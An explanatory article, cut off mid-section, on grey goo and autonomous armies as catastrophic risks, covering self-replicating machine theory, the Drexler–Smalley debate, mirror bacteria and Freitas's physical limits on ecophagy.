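# Grey goo and the chrome army: self-replicating and autonomous weapons as catastrophic risks

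## Self-replicating machines, autonomous weapons and the two scenarios

Grey goo is a hypothetical catastrophe in which machines that copy themselves multiply without limit by consuming the natural environment. In the usual version, microscopic machines take plants, animals and soil apart and use the atoms to build more machines. Each new machine does the same, so the population grows until little of the living world is left. Nobody has built a machine that could do this. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler named the scenario in 1986 in *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about nanotechnology.

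In the second scenario, a government or some other group builds drones, vehicles and ships that choose and attack targets on their own, and builds so many that no opponent can stop them. "Chrome army" is a nickname for such a force, not a standard term. A plainer name is "autonomous army", meaning a force of autonomous weapons large enough to fight without soldiers. No country has one, but the weapons it would need are much closer to being available than anything in the grey goo scenario, because the basic technology exists and armed forces already use parts of it.

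### Machines that copy themselves

The idea of a machine that builds a copy of itself is older than nanotechnology, and it once seemed logically suspect. Animals and plants reproduce without losing complexity, but it seemed that a machine could only make things simpler than itself, because it would have to contain a complete description of whatever it built, plus the equipment to read that description and carry it out. The mathematician John von Neumann set out this difficulty and resolved it in a 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*.

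Von Neumann imagined a machine sitting in a reservoir full of floating, ready-made parts, of about a dozen kinds. It has three units:

1. A constructor reads a set of instructions and builds whatever machine they describe.
2. A copier duplicates the instructions, without interpreting them.
3. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, puts the new instructions into the new machine and lets it go.

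When this machine receives the instructions for building a constructor, a copier and a controller, it builds another of each, copies the instructions and inserts the copy into the new machine. The new machine is identical to the first and can repeat the process. The design works because the machine uses its instructions twice, once as a plan to follow and once as an object to copy. The plan therefore never has to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain a description of that description, and so on forever. Von Neumann compared the instructions to a gene five years before biologists worked out the structure of DNA.

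He added an extension that matters for weapons as well as goo. If the instructions also describe another machine, the parent will build that machine along with its own copy. A self-copying machine can therefore be a factory for anything that its parts and instructions allow.

The argument leaves out nearly everything that would make such a machine dangerous. In *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of the subject, Taylor and Dorin (2020) point out that von Neumann's design did not deal with fuel or energy and could not maintain itself, so outside damage could easily break it. They compare it to an enormous Lego kit whose instruction manual is also made of Lego. The kit can read and copy its own manual, but it needs somebody to supply the bricks.

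Two kinds of machine can copy themselves. An autoproductive system, such as von Neumann's machine, is a manufacturing system that can make another like itself, but only with supplied parts, energy or instructions. A free-living replicator gathers materials and energy from an unprepared environment and copies itself without help, as a weed does. Grey goo requires free-living replicators, because an autoproductive system stops when it leaves its factory.

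Proposals for machines that could reproduce using natural materials came soon after. In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore suggested "artificial living plants" that would sit on the seashore, feed on air, water, soil and sunlight, and multiply until people harvested them for their materials. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1972) went further in *The World, The Flesh and the Devil*, a lecture at Birkbeck College in London. He expected that within a century engineers would learn to build an "egg machine" that would grow, with its descendants, into an industrial complex able to build cities or raise chickens. Dyson was mostly enthusiastic. He thought the technology could end economic scarcity, and assumed that people would always control the programs. But he also warned that, used unwisely, "it offers a rapid road to ecological disaster", and he guessed that people might strictly limit such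 machines on Earth. He said corals and oysters might collect minerals from the sea more quietly. He thought the machines belonged on the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, where they could live on sunlight and rock.

Dyson did not explain how the disaster would happen. Freitas and Merkle nonetheless count him as perhaps one of the earliest scientists to voice the worry in their technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Fiction about machines displacing living things came well before him, going back to the 1910s. In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), a network of automatic factories keeps stripping the planet of minerals after a war because the survivors cannot tell it that the war is over. The story is closer to a mixture of the two scenarios than to either one.

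### Thirty-six doublings in ten hours

Drexler proposed a much smaller self-replicating machine and gave figures for it. In his proposal, now called molecular manufacturing, machines would build products by placing molecules one at a time in a controlled way. The basic tool, an "assembler", would be a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long, and it would follow instructions from a tape.

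Freitas and Merkle reprint the passage in which Drexler estimated how fast a self-replicating machine might copy itself. He added up the atoms in several arms, a tape reader, some chemical processors and a simple computer, got fewer than 150 million, and assumed a billion to be safe. Because a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules per second, he assumed that the machine could place a million atoms per second. At that rate it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly what a bacterium needs under good conditions.

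This figure is the replication time, the time a replicator needs to make its own mass in new replicators. Drexler then imagined one replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. If only the original did any building, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies build too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. Starting from one machine, the number after a time *t*, with replication time *T*, is

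N = 2^(t/T)

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, hence 36 doublings, and 2^36 is a little over 68 billion.

The weights are just as striking. Suppose that each replicator weighs as much as a billion carbon atoms, about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms. Then the growth runs like this:

| Time elapsed | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours 33 minutes | 20 | about 1 million | 20 billionths of a gram |
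| 10 hours | 36 | about 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 7 × 10^19 | 1.5 tonnes |
| 38 hours 20 minutes | 138 | 3 × 10^41 | more than the Earth |

After ten hours there are nearly 69 billion machines, and together they weigh about as much as a coarse grain of sand. Eight hours later they weigh as much as a car. Exponential growth is easy to miss early on, and the final doubling always accounts for half the total.

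The last row is impossible, and Drexler ended the example by remarking that the bottle would have run dry long before. The doubling continues only while every machine has the material and energy it needs, and the bottle in the example contains exactly the right chemicals. Drexler was explicit that assemblers "will not replicate by themselves". The calculation shows how fast replicators would multiply with perfect supplies, but it isn't evidence that a forest or an ocean could provide those supplies.

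### How grey goo became famous

Grey goo takes up only two paragraphs and a note in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to promote nanotechnology, quotes the passage on its website. Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that eat anything, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought such replicators could easily be too small and too quick to stop, "at least if we make no preparation", though retellings tend to omit that condition. The machines need not be grey or gooey. The name is about their value, since they could outcompete living things and still be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass.

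The magazine *Omni* brought the idea of grey goo to a wide readership in November 1986. The idea drew attention again in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy wanted scientists to give up some lines of research altogether. His essay warned that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident", a phrase quoted by the science journalist Roger Highfield. The essay prompted Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, to make the first quantitative study of the scenario later that spring. In it, he called the consumption of the biosphere by replicators "ecophagy".

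Highfield thought that the popular press only became excited once Prince Charles, now King Charles III, took an interest in 2003. The Prince appears not to have feared grey goo, although that is the story most people remember and the one Time's *little worries* reported. Times Higher Education's *IoP invites prince to meet 'grey-goo' experts* (2003) reports that he asked to meet scientists about nanotechnology's "enormous environmental and social risks", a much broader complaint. According to The Independent, news of a meeting he was planning got out early, and the coverage focused on the most spectacular and least probable danger. In *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, which the *Independent on Sunday* ran in July 2004, the Prince said that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet.

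By 2004 Drexler had also tired of the term "grey goo", and he told *Nature* that he wished he had never used it. In a BBC report, *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'* (Rincon, 2004), he said that he had underestimated the effect of his words and that machines which copy themselves exponentially were unlikely ever to be widely used. That year he and Chris Phoenix argued in a paper that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called the scenario "an obsolete distraction".

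The same article criticizes the *Sydney Morning Herald*'s account of Drexler's view. The newspaper reported that he saw nothing to fear from nanotechnology, and then, two sentences later, that he considered "powerful non-replicating weapons" a far more serious danger. The first statement was muddled, but the second was accurate. He had stopped worrying much about runaway copying but still worried about people with very good factories deliberately making huge numbers of weapons. An autonomous army is a danger of that kind, and ordinary factories could produce one.

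### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It differs from other weapons in who picks the target and when. The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches a video feed, picks the target during the flight and fires. The drone is not an autonomous weapon even if it can hold its course and land by itself. With a pre-programmed weapon, such as a cruise missile aimed at fixed coordinates, a person picks the target before launch. The person who launches an autonomous weapon decides where it may search and what type of target it may attack, such as a tank. Software compares sensor data with that description, and the weapon attacks when there is a match. The person who launched it does not know in advance which tank it will attack, or whether the software will mistake something else for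 a tank.

The boundaries of the category "autonomous weapons" are unclear. Zachary Kallenborn, a think-tank researcher interviewed in Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024), complains that the term covers "an incredibly broad scale of different things", some of them probably unimportant. A loose reading of the definition includes landmines, which explode under whoever steps on them, while a strict reading may exclude a drone whose operator had two seconds to call off the strike.

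The first use of such a weapon is also hard to date. The usual candidate is a drone that, according to a United Nations report, may have attacked militia fighters on its own in Libya in 2020. Undark notes that it is difficult to prove no person was involved at any point. Weapons with varying degrees of human involvement have continued to appear on battlefields since then. The Nation (2024) describes work by the United States and other powers on uncrewed planes, tanks, ships and submarines that can operate autonomously, including an American combat aircraft meant to accompany piloted ones on high-risk missions.

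Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for their speed. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* reports the common argument that fighting now unfolds too fast for people to make the decisions, and presents it as alarming. According to the article, people who take less than a minute to think tend to overlook contradictory information and suppress their doubts. If that is right, a commander who has to keep up with machines will decide badly, but handing over the decision means giving up the chance to notice a mistake. Autonomy could also allow larger forces. A remotely piloted force needs operators for its aircraft, while an autonomous one could in principle grow as fast as factories could supply it.

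### How bad, and what would have to be true

A global catastrophe harms a large part of humanity, while an existential catastrophe is extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. Grey goo that consumed the whole biosphere would be an existential catastrophe because nobody would survive. An autonomous army might cause an existential catastrophe without causing extinction, if it let a small group rule everyone else permanently. A weapon that could kill on an enormous scale is therefore not necessarily an existential risk.

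The danger in both scenarios depends on four questions. The first is whether anyone can build the machines, which depends on physics and chemistry for grey goo and mostly on production and reliability for an autonomous army. The second is how much harm the machines could do before they ran short of energy, raw material, ammunition or targets. The third is whether anyone could stop them once they had started. The fourth is whether governments and engineers could prevent the scenario altogether, since the best time to act may be before anything dangerous exists.

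## Can a machine that copies itself from wild materials be built?

The case for fearing grey goo depends on a free-living replicator being possible, and on either somebody having a reason to build one or a plausible way for one to arise by accident. Bacteria are free-living replicators, so we know that some kinds are possible. The dispute is about whether engineers could build a different kind, made of tougher materials and able to live on almost anything, as Drexler imagined.

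### Five jobs for a free-living replicator

Drexler's imaginary replicator floated in a bottle of exactly the right chemicals. A machine in a forest or an ocean would have far more to do:

1. It must gather raw material and purify it. Soil is a mixture of minerals, water, and living and dead matter. The machine has to find the atoms it needs, break the bonds that hold them and get rid of everything else. An arm that places molecules one at a time also needs identical molecules in identical positions, so a little dirt could jam it.
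2. It must get energy, either from sunlight or from a chemical fuel that it also has to find.
3. It must carry a complete set of instructions and something to read them with.
4. It must move, or at least drift, once it has used up the supplies nearby.
5. It must build another machine as complex as itself, including all the equipment for the first four jobs.

The last job makes the others harder. Every filter or fuel cell adds parts that the machine must be able to make, and it must also be able to make the tools for making them.

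In engineering, "closure" is the share of its parts, materials and energy that a production system can supply for itself. A free-living replicator needs complete closure, and getting close doesn't help much. If 99% of a replicator's mass comes from soil and the other 1% is a component that only a factory can make, a tonne of that component allows at most 100 tonnes of replicators, however fast they copy themselves. In general, if a fraction *v* of each machine's mass has to come from outside, and the outside supply has a total mass *S*, the machines' total mass can't exceed *S*/*v*, so there is always a limit unless *v* is zero.

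### Factories that could not run wild

Phoenix and Drexler argued in a 2004 paper that an efficient molecular factory would need none of the equipment for operating in the wild. They compared such a factory to a set of blacksmith's tools. A smith can use a hammer, tongs and an anvil to make another set, so in a sense the tools can reproduce. But they can't spread on their own, because they need a smith, iron and a fire.

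In a molecular factory, a computer would take the place of the smith. Pure feedstock, power and instructions would all come from outside. The factory could make another factory, so output would still grow exponentially. But it would be an autoproductive system, and would stop when its owner shut off the feedstock.

Freitas and Merkle describe a scheme of this type called exponential assembly. Tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms, doubling in number until they cover both surfaces. But the arms need ready-made parts, outside power and a computer that coordinates their movements, so Freitas and Merkle call the system "inherently safe".

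Efficiency matters because companies would have a reason to drift towards the dangerous design if the safe one were slower or more expensive. Drexler thought the safe one had the advantage. In Times Higher Education, he said the paper's message was that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. That seems right for most products. A machine that has to carry equipment for refining materials and generating power has less room for useful work, and a customer who wants a computer gains nothing if the machine that makes it can also use wild materials.

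This undercuts the third premise, the accident. A printing press with a broken safety switch may injure its operator, but it won't start cutting down trees to make paper. Similarly, a fault in a molecular factory could ruin its products or wreck the factory, but it could not supply the missing equipment for finding and digesting wild materials. Evolution wouldn't supply it either. Living things can evolve because many small changes to their genes leave them working, so improvements can build up. Most random changes to the plans of a precise machine break it, and Phoenix and Drexler argued that a factory need not have the capacity for gradual mutation.

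The argument shows only that engineers can design accidents out if they choose to. The machine Drexler described in 1986 was much closer to a small, self-contained copier than his later factories were. A laboratory that built mobile replicators and designed them to consume common materials would bring back the risk of accidents.

The second premise concerns motive. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody with advanced molecular manufacturing could build a free-living replicator on purpose, but they thought it would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. An army would do better with weapons that do not replicate, because they are easier to build and aim.

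This argument is persuasive about armies, but others might build such a machine. Moore's artificial plants and some of Dyson's machines were meant to make a profit using wild materials, and sunlight and seawater cost less than purified feedstock. A person who wanted to kill indiscriminately wouldn't care about aim. So some motive exists, though it is weak, and whether it matters depends on how hard the machine would be to build.

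### Smalley and Drexler on molecular assemblers

The best-known criticism of Drexler's proposal came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, who published two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The "fat fingers" objection was that an assembler would need several manipulators to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these manipulators, being made of atoms themselves, would not fit into the space. The "sticky fingers" objection was that atoms would stick to the manipulators and not come off.

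Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003, which the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler first replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would bring whole reactive molecules together, much as enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions in living cells) and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) do. The atoms inside each molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so nothing has to hold them one by one.

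Smalley then used the comparison with enzymes to argue against him. A machine that uses enzymes needs water, Smalley argued, so it cannot make anything that water would destroy. Biology produces wood and bone but no steel, copper or crystals of silicon. A machine that works without water, he wrote, depends on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". He also asked how the machine would detect a damaged enzyme, replace it and correct its own errors.

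In his second letter, Drexler chose the dry version. His factories would have computers, conveyors, and positioning devices of various sizes, but "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The smallest positioning devices would press molecules together at chosen points. Molecules in a liquid meet at random and in any orientation, and Drexler argued that controlling their positions would prevent most unwanted encounters. He also argued that, with suitable molecules, a device could carry out about a million steps per second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. He referred Smalley to his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, for the calculations.

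Smalley replied that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will get a reaction, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Many atoms shift at once in a reaction, and guiding them requires something wrapped around the molecules, which is roughly what an enzyme is. He suspected that a mechanical arm could do very few reactions reliably. He ended by telling Drexler that he and those around him had "scared our children".

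Smalley's original objection was to a machine with atom-sized fingers, so it doesn't seem to apply to Drexler's published proposals, which worked differently. Smalley also overstated enzymes' need for water, since chemists had known from the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. He treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a sign that none existed, which doesn't follow. His question about the list of reactions was much better, and Drexler answered it with calculations and analogies because he had no device to show.

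A machine that copies itself would have to make very few mistakes. If it places a billion atoms, Drexler's round figure, one at a time and makes a mistake with probability *p* each time, the chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000,000, which is very close to e^(−1,000,000,000 *p*). At one mistake per billion placements, about 37% of the copies are perfect. At one per hundred million, only about one copy in 22,000 is perfect. A good design would tolerate some mistakes, and Drexler planned on spare parts for that purpose. But a machine that got even one reaction in a thousand wrong would put a million faults in every copy, which would be hard for a design to tolerate.

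The dispute matters less for grey goo than its fame suggests. If Drexler was right, molecular manufacturing would work, but in factories that cannot gather their own raw materials. If Smalley was right, the only molecular machines able to copy themselves would be water-based and something like bacteria, with what he called "a long list of vulnerabilities and limitations". On either view, it would take a lot of extra engineering to make tough, dry, dust-sized machines that could copy themselves from almost any material.

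Britain's scientific academies were closer to Smalley's view. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported on a workshop held with the Royal Academy of Engineering. Many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, and some experts there wanted more study of a nearer danger, the possible harm to health from ordinary nanoparticles. The academies' full report, published in July 2004, found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines could exist, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or companies. The next month, Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) called the devouring machines "probably wide of the mark", though it still expected great benefits from radical kinds of nanotechnology.

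"Physically impossible" is too strong, because every pond is full of microbes, which are self-replicating machines about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The finding that nothing in the literature showed how to build a mechanical version is easier to defend, and it remains true.

### Molecular manufacturing in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has built an assembler or a molecular factory. News about "nanotechnology" is a poor guide to progress, because the word now often refers to materials science and the fabrication of small devices. In an interview published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler distinguished this work from his own proposal, which he had by then renamed "atomically precise manufacturing".

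Two lines of research bear on this question. In one, researchers move atoms with the tip of a scanning probe microscope, an instrument with a needle fine enough to detect individual atoms on a surface. Researchers at IBM used one in 1989 to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Those atoms only rested on the surface, whereas building something solid requires making and breaking strong chemical bonds. In 2025 a team at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, that included Freitas and Merkle reported using specially made molecules to pull hydrogen atoms off silicon repeatably. This is a small but real step in the direction Drexler described. At one atom per second, a billion-atom machine would take about 32 years to build. Drexler's 17-minute replication time assumed a million atoms per second.

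The other line of research uses proteins. In his letters to Smalley, Drexler recommended starting with molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid, then using those to gain increasing control. Protein design has since improved greatly, largely through artificial intelligence, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to people who developed it. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published enzymes, designed from scratch with the help of AI, that carry out a reaction in several steps. But each enzyme is a single tool that cannot copy itself. Living cells make it from a gene that people insert.

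Attempts to build a cell show most clearly how far off such a machine is. Biologists have been able to extract ribosomes and other working machinery from cells for decades, so they don't have to design it. They can also supply all the energy and ingredients. Even so, Zhu (2025), a chemical biologist writing in *Nature*, points out that no laboratory has got this machinery to produce all of a cell's essential components in a test tube. Researchers have therefore not reached full closure even with working parts and every ingredient supplied. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria published in October 2026, confirm that nobody has yet assembled a living organism from its separate ingredients.

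### Why bacteria have not eaten the world

A fast-growing bacterium divides about every 20 minutes, nearly as often as Drexler's replicator, so with unlimited food its descendants would also soon outweigh the Earth. Yet bacteria have lived throughout the oceans and soil for billions of years without consuming the biosphere. Sceptics about grey goo often point this out, and it is a good argument, though a limited one.

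Running out of food is the most obvious limit on bacterial growth, since a population that doubles every 20 minutes soon uses up whatever it's eating. Each species can also digest only a limited range of things, partly because making enzymes to digest other things takes material and energy. Other organisms also kill bacteria in huge numbers. Viruses called phages infect them, single-celled grazers swallow them, and rival bacteria poison them. Cooper and Sweere name phages as the most common cause of bacterial death.

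The first two checks would limit a mechanical replicator at least as severely as they limit a bacterium. It would have to find food, and if it could digest wood, rock and seaweed, it would need tools for all three, which would make it bigger and slower to copy. Energy and heat would also limit its growth. But it might escape the third check, because viruses couldn't infect a machine without genes and amoebas couldn't digest one made of diamond. Bacteria are therefore good evidence that hunger limits replicators, but much weaker evidence about a replicator that nothing eats.

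The fact that evolution hasn't produced a world-eating organism doesn't show that one is impossible. Evolution works by small steps, each of which has to produce an organism that survives, and some designs can't be reached that way. Replicators have also changed the planet before. More than two billion years ago, bacteria that lived on sunlight filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of what was then alive.

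### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical replicators that evolution could not produce and predators might not be able to eat. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. On its own, it would work just as well as an ordinary bacterium, but its molecules would not fit those of any other living thing.

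In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a December 2024 commentary in *Science*, 38 scientists warned against ever making a mirror bacterium (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They explained that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules and might therefore miss a mirror bacterium. Phages could not infect it, and many of the creatures that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. The group could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". Some of its members had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day, and most had begun as sceptics, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as alarmism.

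In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) described the warning as one of existential risk to humanity. The commentary itself was more guarded, calling the analysis uncertain and asking other scientists to look for mistakes.

Most of the argument since then has been about what a mirror bacterium could eat. It would struggle to use ordinary sugars and many other nutrients for the same reason that its predators would struggle to eat it. Because the problem is symmetrical, researchers can test this safely by feeding mirror-image nutrients to ordinary bacteria. Workshop slides published by the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, show results for the bacterium *Acinetobacter baylyi*. They describe it as an extreme example but report that there appears in general to be "a huge growth defect in a mirror environment".

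Cooper and Sweere accept that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly than ordinary bacteria, but they don't expect them to starve. Many useful nutrients, including various fats and minerals, have no handedness, so a mirror bacterium could use them as well as an ordinary one could. Their numbers could still rise despite slow growth if few of them died.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the ordinary bacteria in a pond have a steady population, with 1.0 births and 1.0 deaths per cell per day. Predators, viruses and rivals cause 0.7 of those deaths, and cold, drying and the like cause 0.3. Mirror bacteria in the same pond get less food and manage only 0.4 births per cell per day. If they escape all the enemies, they have only 0.3 deaths, so they gain 0.1 per cell per day and double in about a week. But if enemies cause only half of the ordinary bacteria's deaths, the mirror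 bacteria have 0.5 deaths a day against 0.4 births, and they die out.

The preprint *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) modelled mirror organisms competing with natural ones and concluded that poor food and established competitors would limit them "across a broad range of ecological conditions". In July, Agashe, Binder and colleagues replied in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (2026) that many of the models gave mirror and natural bacteria the same death rate. That assumption removes the main advantage mirror bacteria are supposed to have, and without an advantage to make up for their worse food, they always lose. When the preprint's models included a predator that ate only natural bacteria, mirror bacteria could invade. The preprint treated this as a special case that applied mainly to damaged ecosystems or unusually strong predators. Agashe and colleagues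 answered that heavy predation is normal in surface waters, living soil and other places rich in food.

The critics' reasoning is sounder, since a model that leaves out predators can't show that escaping them is useless. But that doesn't mean invasion is likely. Its likelihood depends on how much growth a mirror bacterium would lose and how many deaths it would avoid, and both would vary from place to place. Neither has been measured, because no mirror bacterium exists yet.

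The evidence on infection is also mixed. Cooper and Sweere point to rare inherited disorders that disable one part of the immune system. Two of these disorders kill 40% or more of the people who have them, even with aggressive treatment, and a mirror bacterium would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables. But some defences don't depend on handedness, and the tools that ordinary germs use to invade tissue would probably fail in mirror form. Zhu adds that bacterial sugar chains vary more in handedness than proteins or DNA do, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than experiments on single mirror molecules suggest.

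Many of the people who make the case for danger have worked together. Cooper, Agashe and several other critics of the preprint also signed the 2024 warning, and Sweere works for a fund set up to promote discussion of the subject. According to the National Academies slides, a relatively small number of scientists brought the issue to everyone else's attention. Checks by outsiders would be valuable, though these connections are no reason to dismiss them.

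Zhu's main reply is that the work is slow. His group, which makes mirror-image molecules, took nearly four years to synthesise a mirror protein fragment of about 470 units, the longest reported when he wrote. It has been working on a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years away from finishing. A living cell would need hundreds or thousands of components, all correctly folded and in the right places. Zhu doesn't deny that a mirror organism could be dangerous, but he concludes that one "lies well beyond the reach of present-day science" and that halting basic research now would be premature.

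The two sides are closer on timing than their tone suggests. The 2024 warning put the ability to make mirror life at least a decade away. In Think Global Health in 2025, two of its signatories gave a range of 10 to 30 years and said they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating it. In October 2026, Cooper and Sweere wrote that mirror bacteria did not yet exist but could plausibly be created within a few decades.

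Mirror bacteria would do their damage by infecting other organisms and crowding them out, while living on much the same modest diet as other bacteria, so they would not be grey goo. But they are a more believable free-living replicator than any machine, because a builder could copy a design that already works. Phoenix and Drexler's factories avoid the risk of accidental spread because they don't need to survive outdoors. Mirror bacteria bring that risk back, since bacteria are adapted to survive and multiply.

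The first mirror bacteria would probably be too fragile to live outside a laboratory, and their makers could also engineer them to need a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature. That nutrient would be another missing 1%, with a supply that people control. Adamala and colleagues did not think this safeguard would be enough, because a living population can evolve to live without the nutrient, and because anyone who could build the dependent bacteria could build a version without the safeguard comparatively easily.

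## How fast replicators could consume the biosphere

If somebody built a free-living replicator that could digest any plant or animal, its descendants could consume the biosphere only as fast as physics allows. Freitas (2000) estimated that speed in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, working through the physical limits one at a time. His main result is that replicators that warmed the Earth by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to finish, which he thought was ample warning. On his own assumptions, the answer should have been a few months, and on other reasonable assumptions it is weeks or less.

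### Growth with nothing in the way

Freitas began by ignoring every obstacle. If each new part starts work as soon as it is complete, a population of replicators with starting mass M₀ grows after a time *t* to

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where τ is the replication time. This is slightly faster than the growth in Drexler's bottle, where a half-built machine did nothing. Here the mass doubles every 0.69τ.

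For M₀, Freitas took the smallest machine he thought plausible. It has two robot arms of a type Drexler had designed and a simple computer, about 70 million atoms in all, and weighs 1.7 × 10^-18 kg. Each arm would place about a million atoms per second, which suggested a replication time of about 100 seconds. For the final mass he looked at carbon, since the machines would consist largely of diamond-like material. Living things hold about 1.1 × 10^15 kg of carbon, by the estimates he used, and carbon is about 23% of their weight. That puts the world's biomass at about 5 × 10^15 kg, or 5 trillion tonnes, of which at most 1.2 × 10^15 kg could become machines. The time from the first machine to the last is then

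t = τ ln(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^-18) ≈ 76τ

With a replication time of 100 seconds, this comes to 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. If the process started with a tonne of machines instead of one, it would still take 46 minutes, whereas doubling the replication time doubles the total. The result therefore depends almost entirely on τ, and 100 seconds is a guess about a machine no one has built. With the 1,000 seconds that Drexler assumed, the total is 21 hours.

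Freitas also considered a replication time of one second, which would let replicators consume the biosphere in 76 seconds, but he thought it was probably unachievable. Their arms would have to move a hundred times faster and would run much hotter, which would cause more errors. He cites a tiny force sensor that gives a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at 27°C, 3% at 227°C and 16% at 727°C.

All these figures assume that the machine can copy itself reliably outdoors, and Freitas later questioned that too. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship" of the Existential Ecophagic Risk*, a request for $30,000 to study the question, he reported calculations on the reactions that would build diamond. The reactions looked extremely reliable at about −193°C, but at room temperature some of them might leave an atom permanently in the wrong place. Spare parts can protect a finished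 machine from such errors but not one still under construction, and a microscopic replicator has no room for several production lines. A factory could avoid the errors by refrigerating the work. If Freitas's suspicion is right, diamond replicators could not multiply in a forest, but the same limit would not necessarily apply to replicators made of other materials.

### Distance and scarce ingredients

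Replicators also have to reach their food. Freitas assumed that they would drift at roughly the average wind speed, 10 metres per second. The far side of the Earth is 20,000 kilometres away, so machines released at one place would need about 23 days to get there, which he rounds up to 30. The time is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of evenly spaced release sites, so it falls to six hours for 10,000 sites and 40 minutes for a million.

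Freitas concluded that distance is not a major obstacle, because someone could first scatter the machines from aircraft. That applies only to a deliberate attack. A laboratory leak would spread from one point, and the machines behind the advancing edge would soon run out of material to consume. If the edge moves at a constant speed, the area behind it grows with the square of the time, which is much slower than exponential growth. A month is short, but it is more than 300 times as long as two hours, and machines that could not fly would take even longer.

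A shortage of sulphur could also slow replication. Nanomachines designed on paper were between 3.65% and 7.98% sulphur by weight, but the human body, which Freitas used as a sample of living matter, is only about 0.2% sulphur. A replicator would therefore have to consume 19 to 41 times its own weight to collect enough, so Freitas allowed for replication to take up to 41 times as long. At that upper limit, two hours becomes about three and a half days.

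The sulphur shortage would also limit the total mass of machines, though Freitas did not calculate this limit. If all living matter is 0.2% sulphur, it contains about 10^13 kg of sulphur. Dividing that by the share of sulphur in each machine gives a maximum of 1.2 to 2.7 × 10^14 kg of machines, between a tenth and a quarter of what the carbon would allow. To exceed that, the machines would have to extract sulphur from soil and rock, where it is even scarcer. But the limit applies only to particular designs, and a designer might avoid it by using less sulphur.

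A more selective replicator could avoid much of this trouble. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from machines that consumed a single uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt, because cars would then carry them to more of it. He estimated that the world's road asphalt amounts to about 0.6% of the mass of living things. Losing the asphalt would be an expensive disaster, but it would leave the forests intact.

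Living matter is the obvious target for a general-purpose replicator because it supplies both carbon and energy. On land it holds about 10^8 joules per square metre, ten times what sunlight delivers in a working day. Burning all of it would use only 0.5% of the oxygen in the air. Ordinary rock holds very little energy. The natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of rock supplies hundreds of billions of times less power than the same volume of working nanomachines would need, so the goo would have no plausible source of power for consuming the whole planet, as it does in some stories.

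To consume the biosphere, replicators would also have to destroy living things faster than they grow back. Freitas estimated that this would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of the biomass each year.

### The heat limit

Building things releases heat, and Freitas found that this restricted fast replicators more than distance or ingredients did. The Earth loses heat by radiating infrared light into space. According to the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature *T*, measured in kelvins. For the whole planet,

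P = 4πR²εσT⁴

where *R* is the Earth's radius, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power) and ε is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the surface radiates. Freitas set ε at 0.97, which makes P about 2.8 × 10^7 × T⁴ watts.

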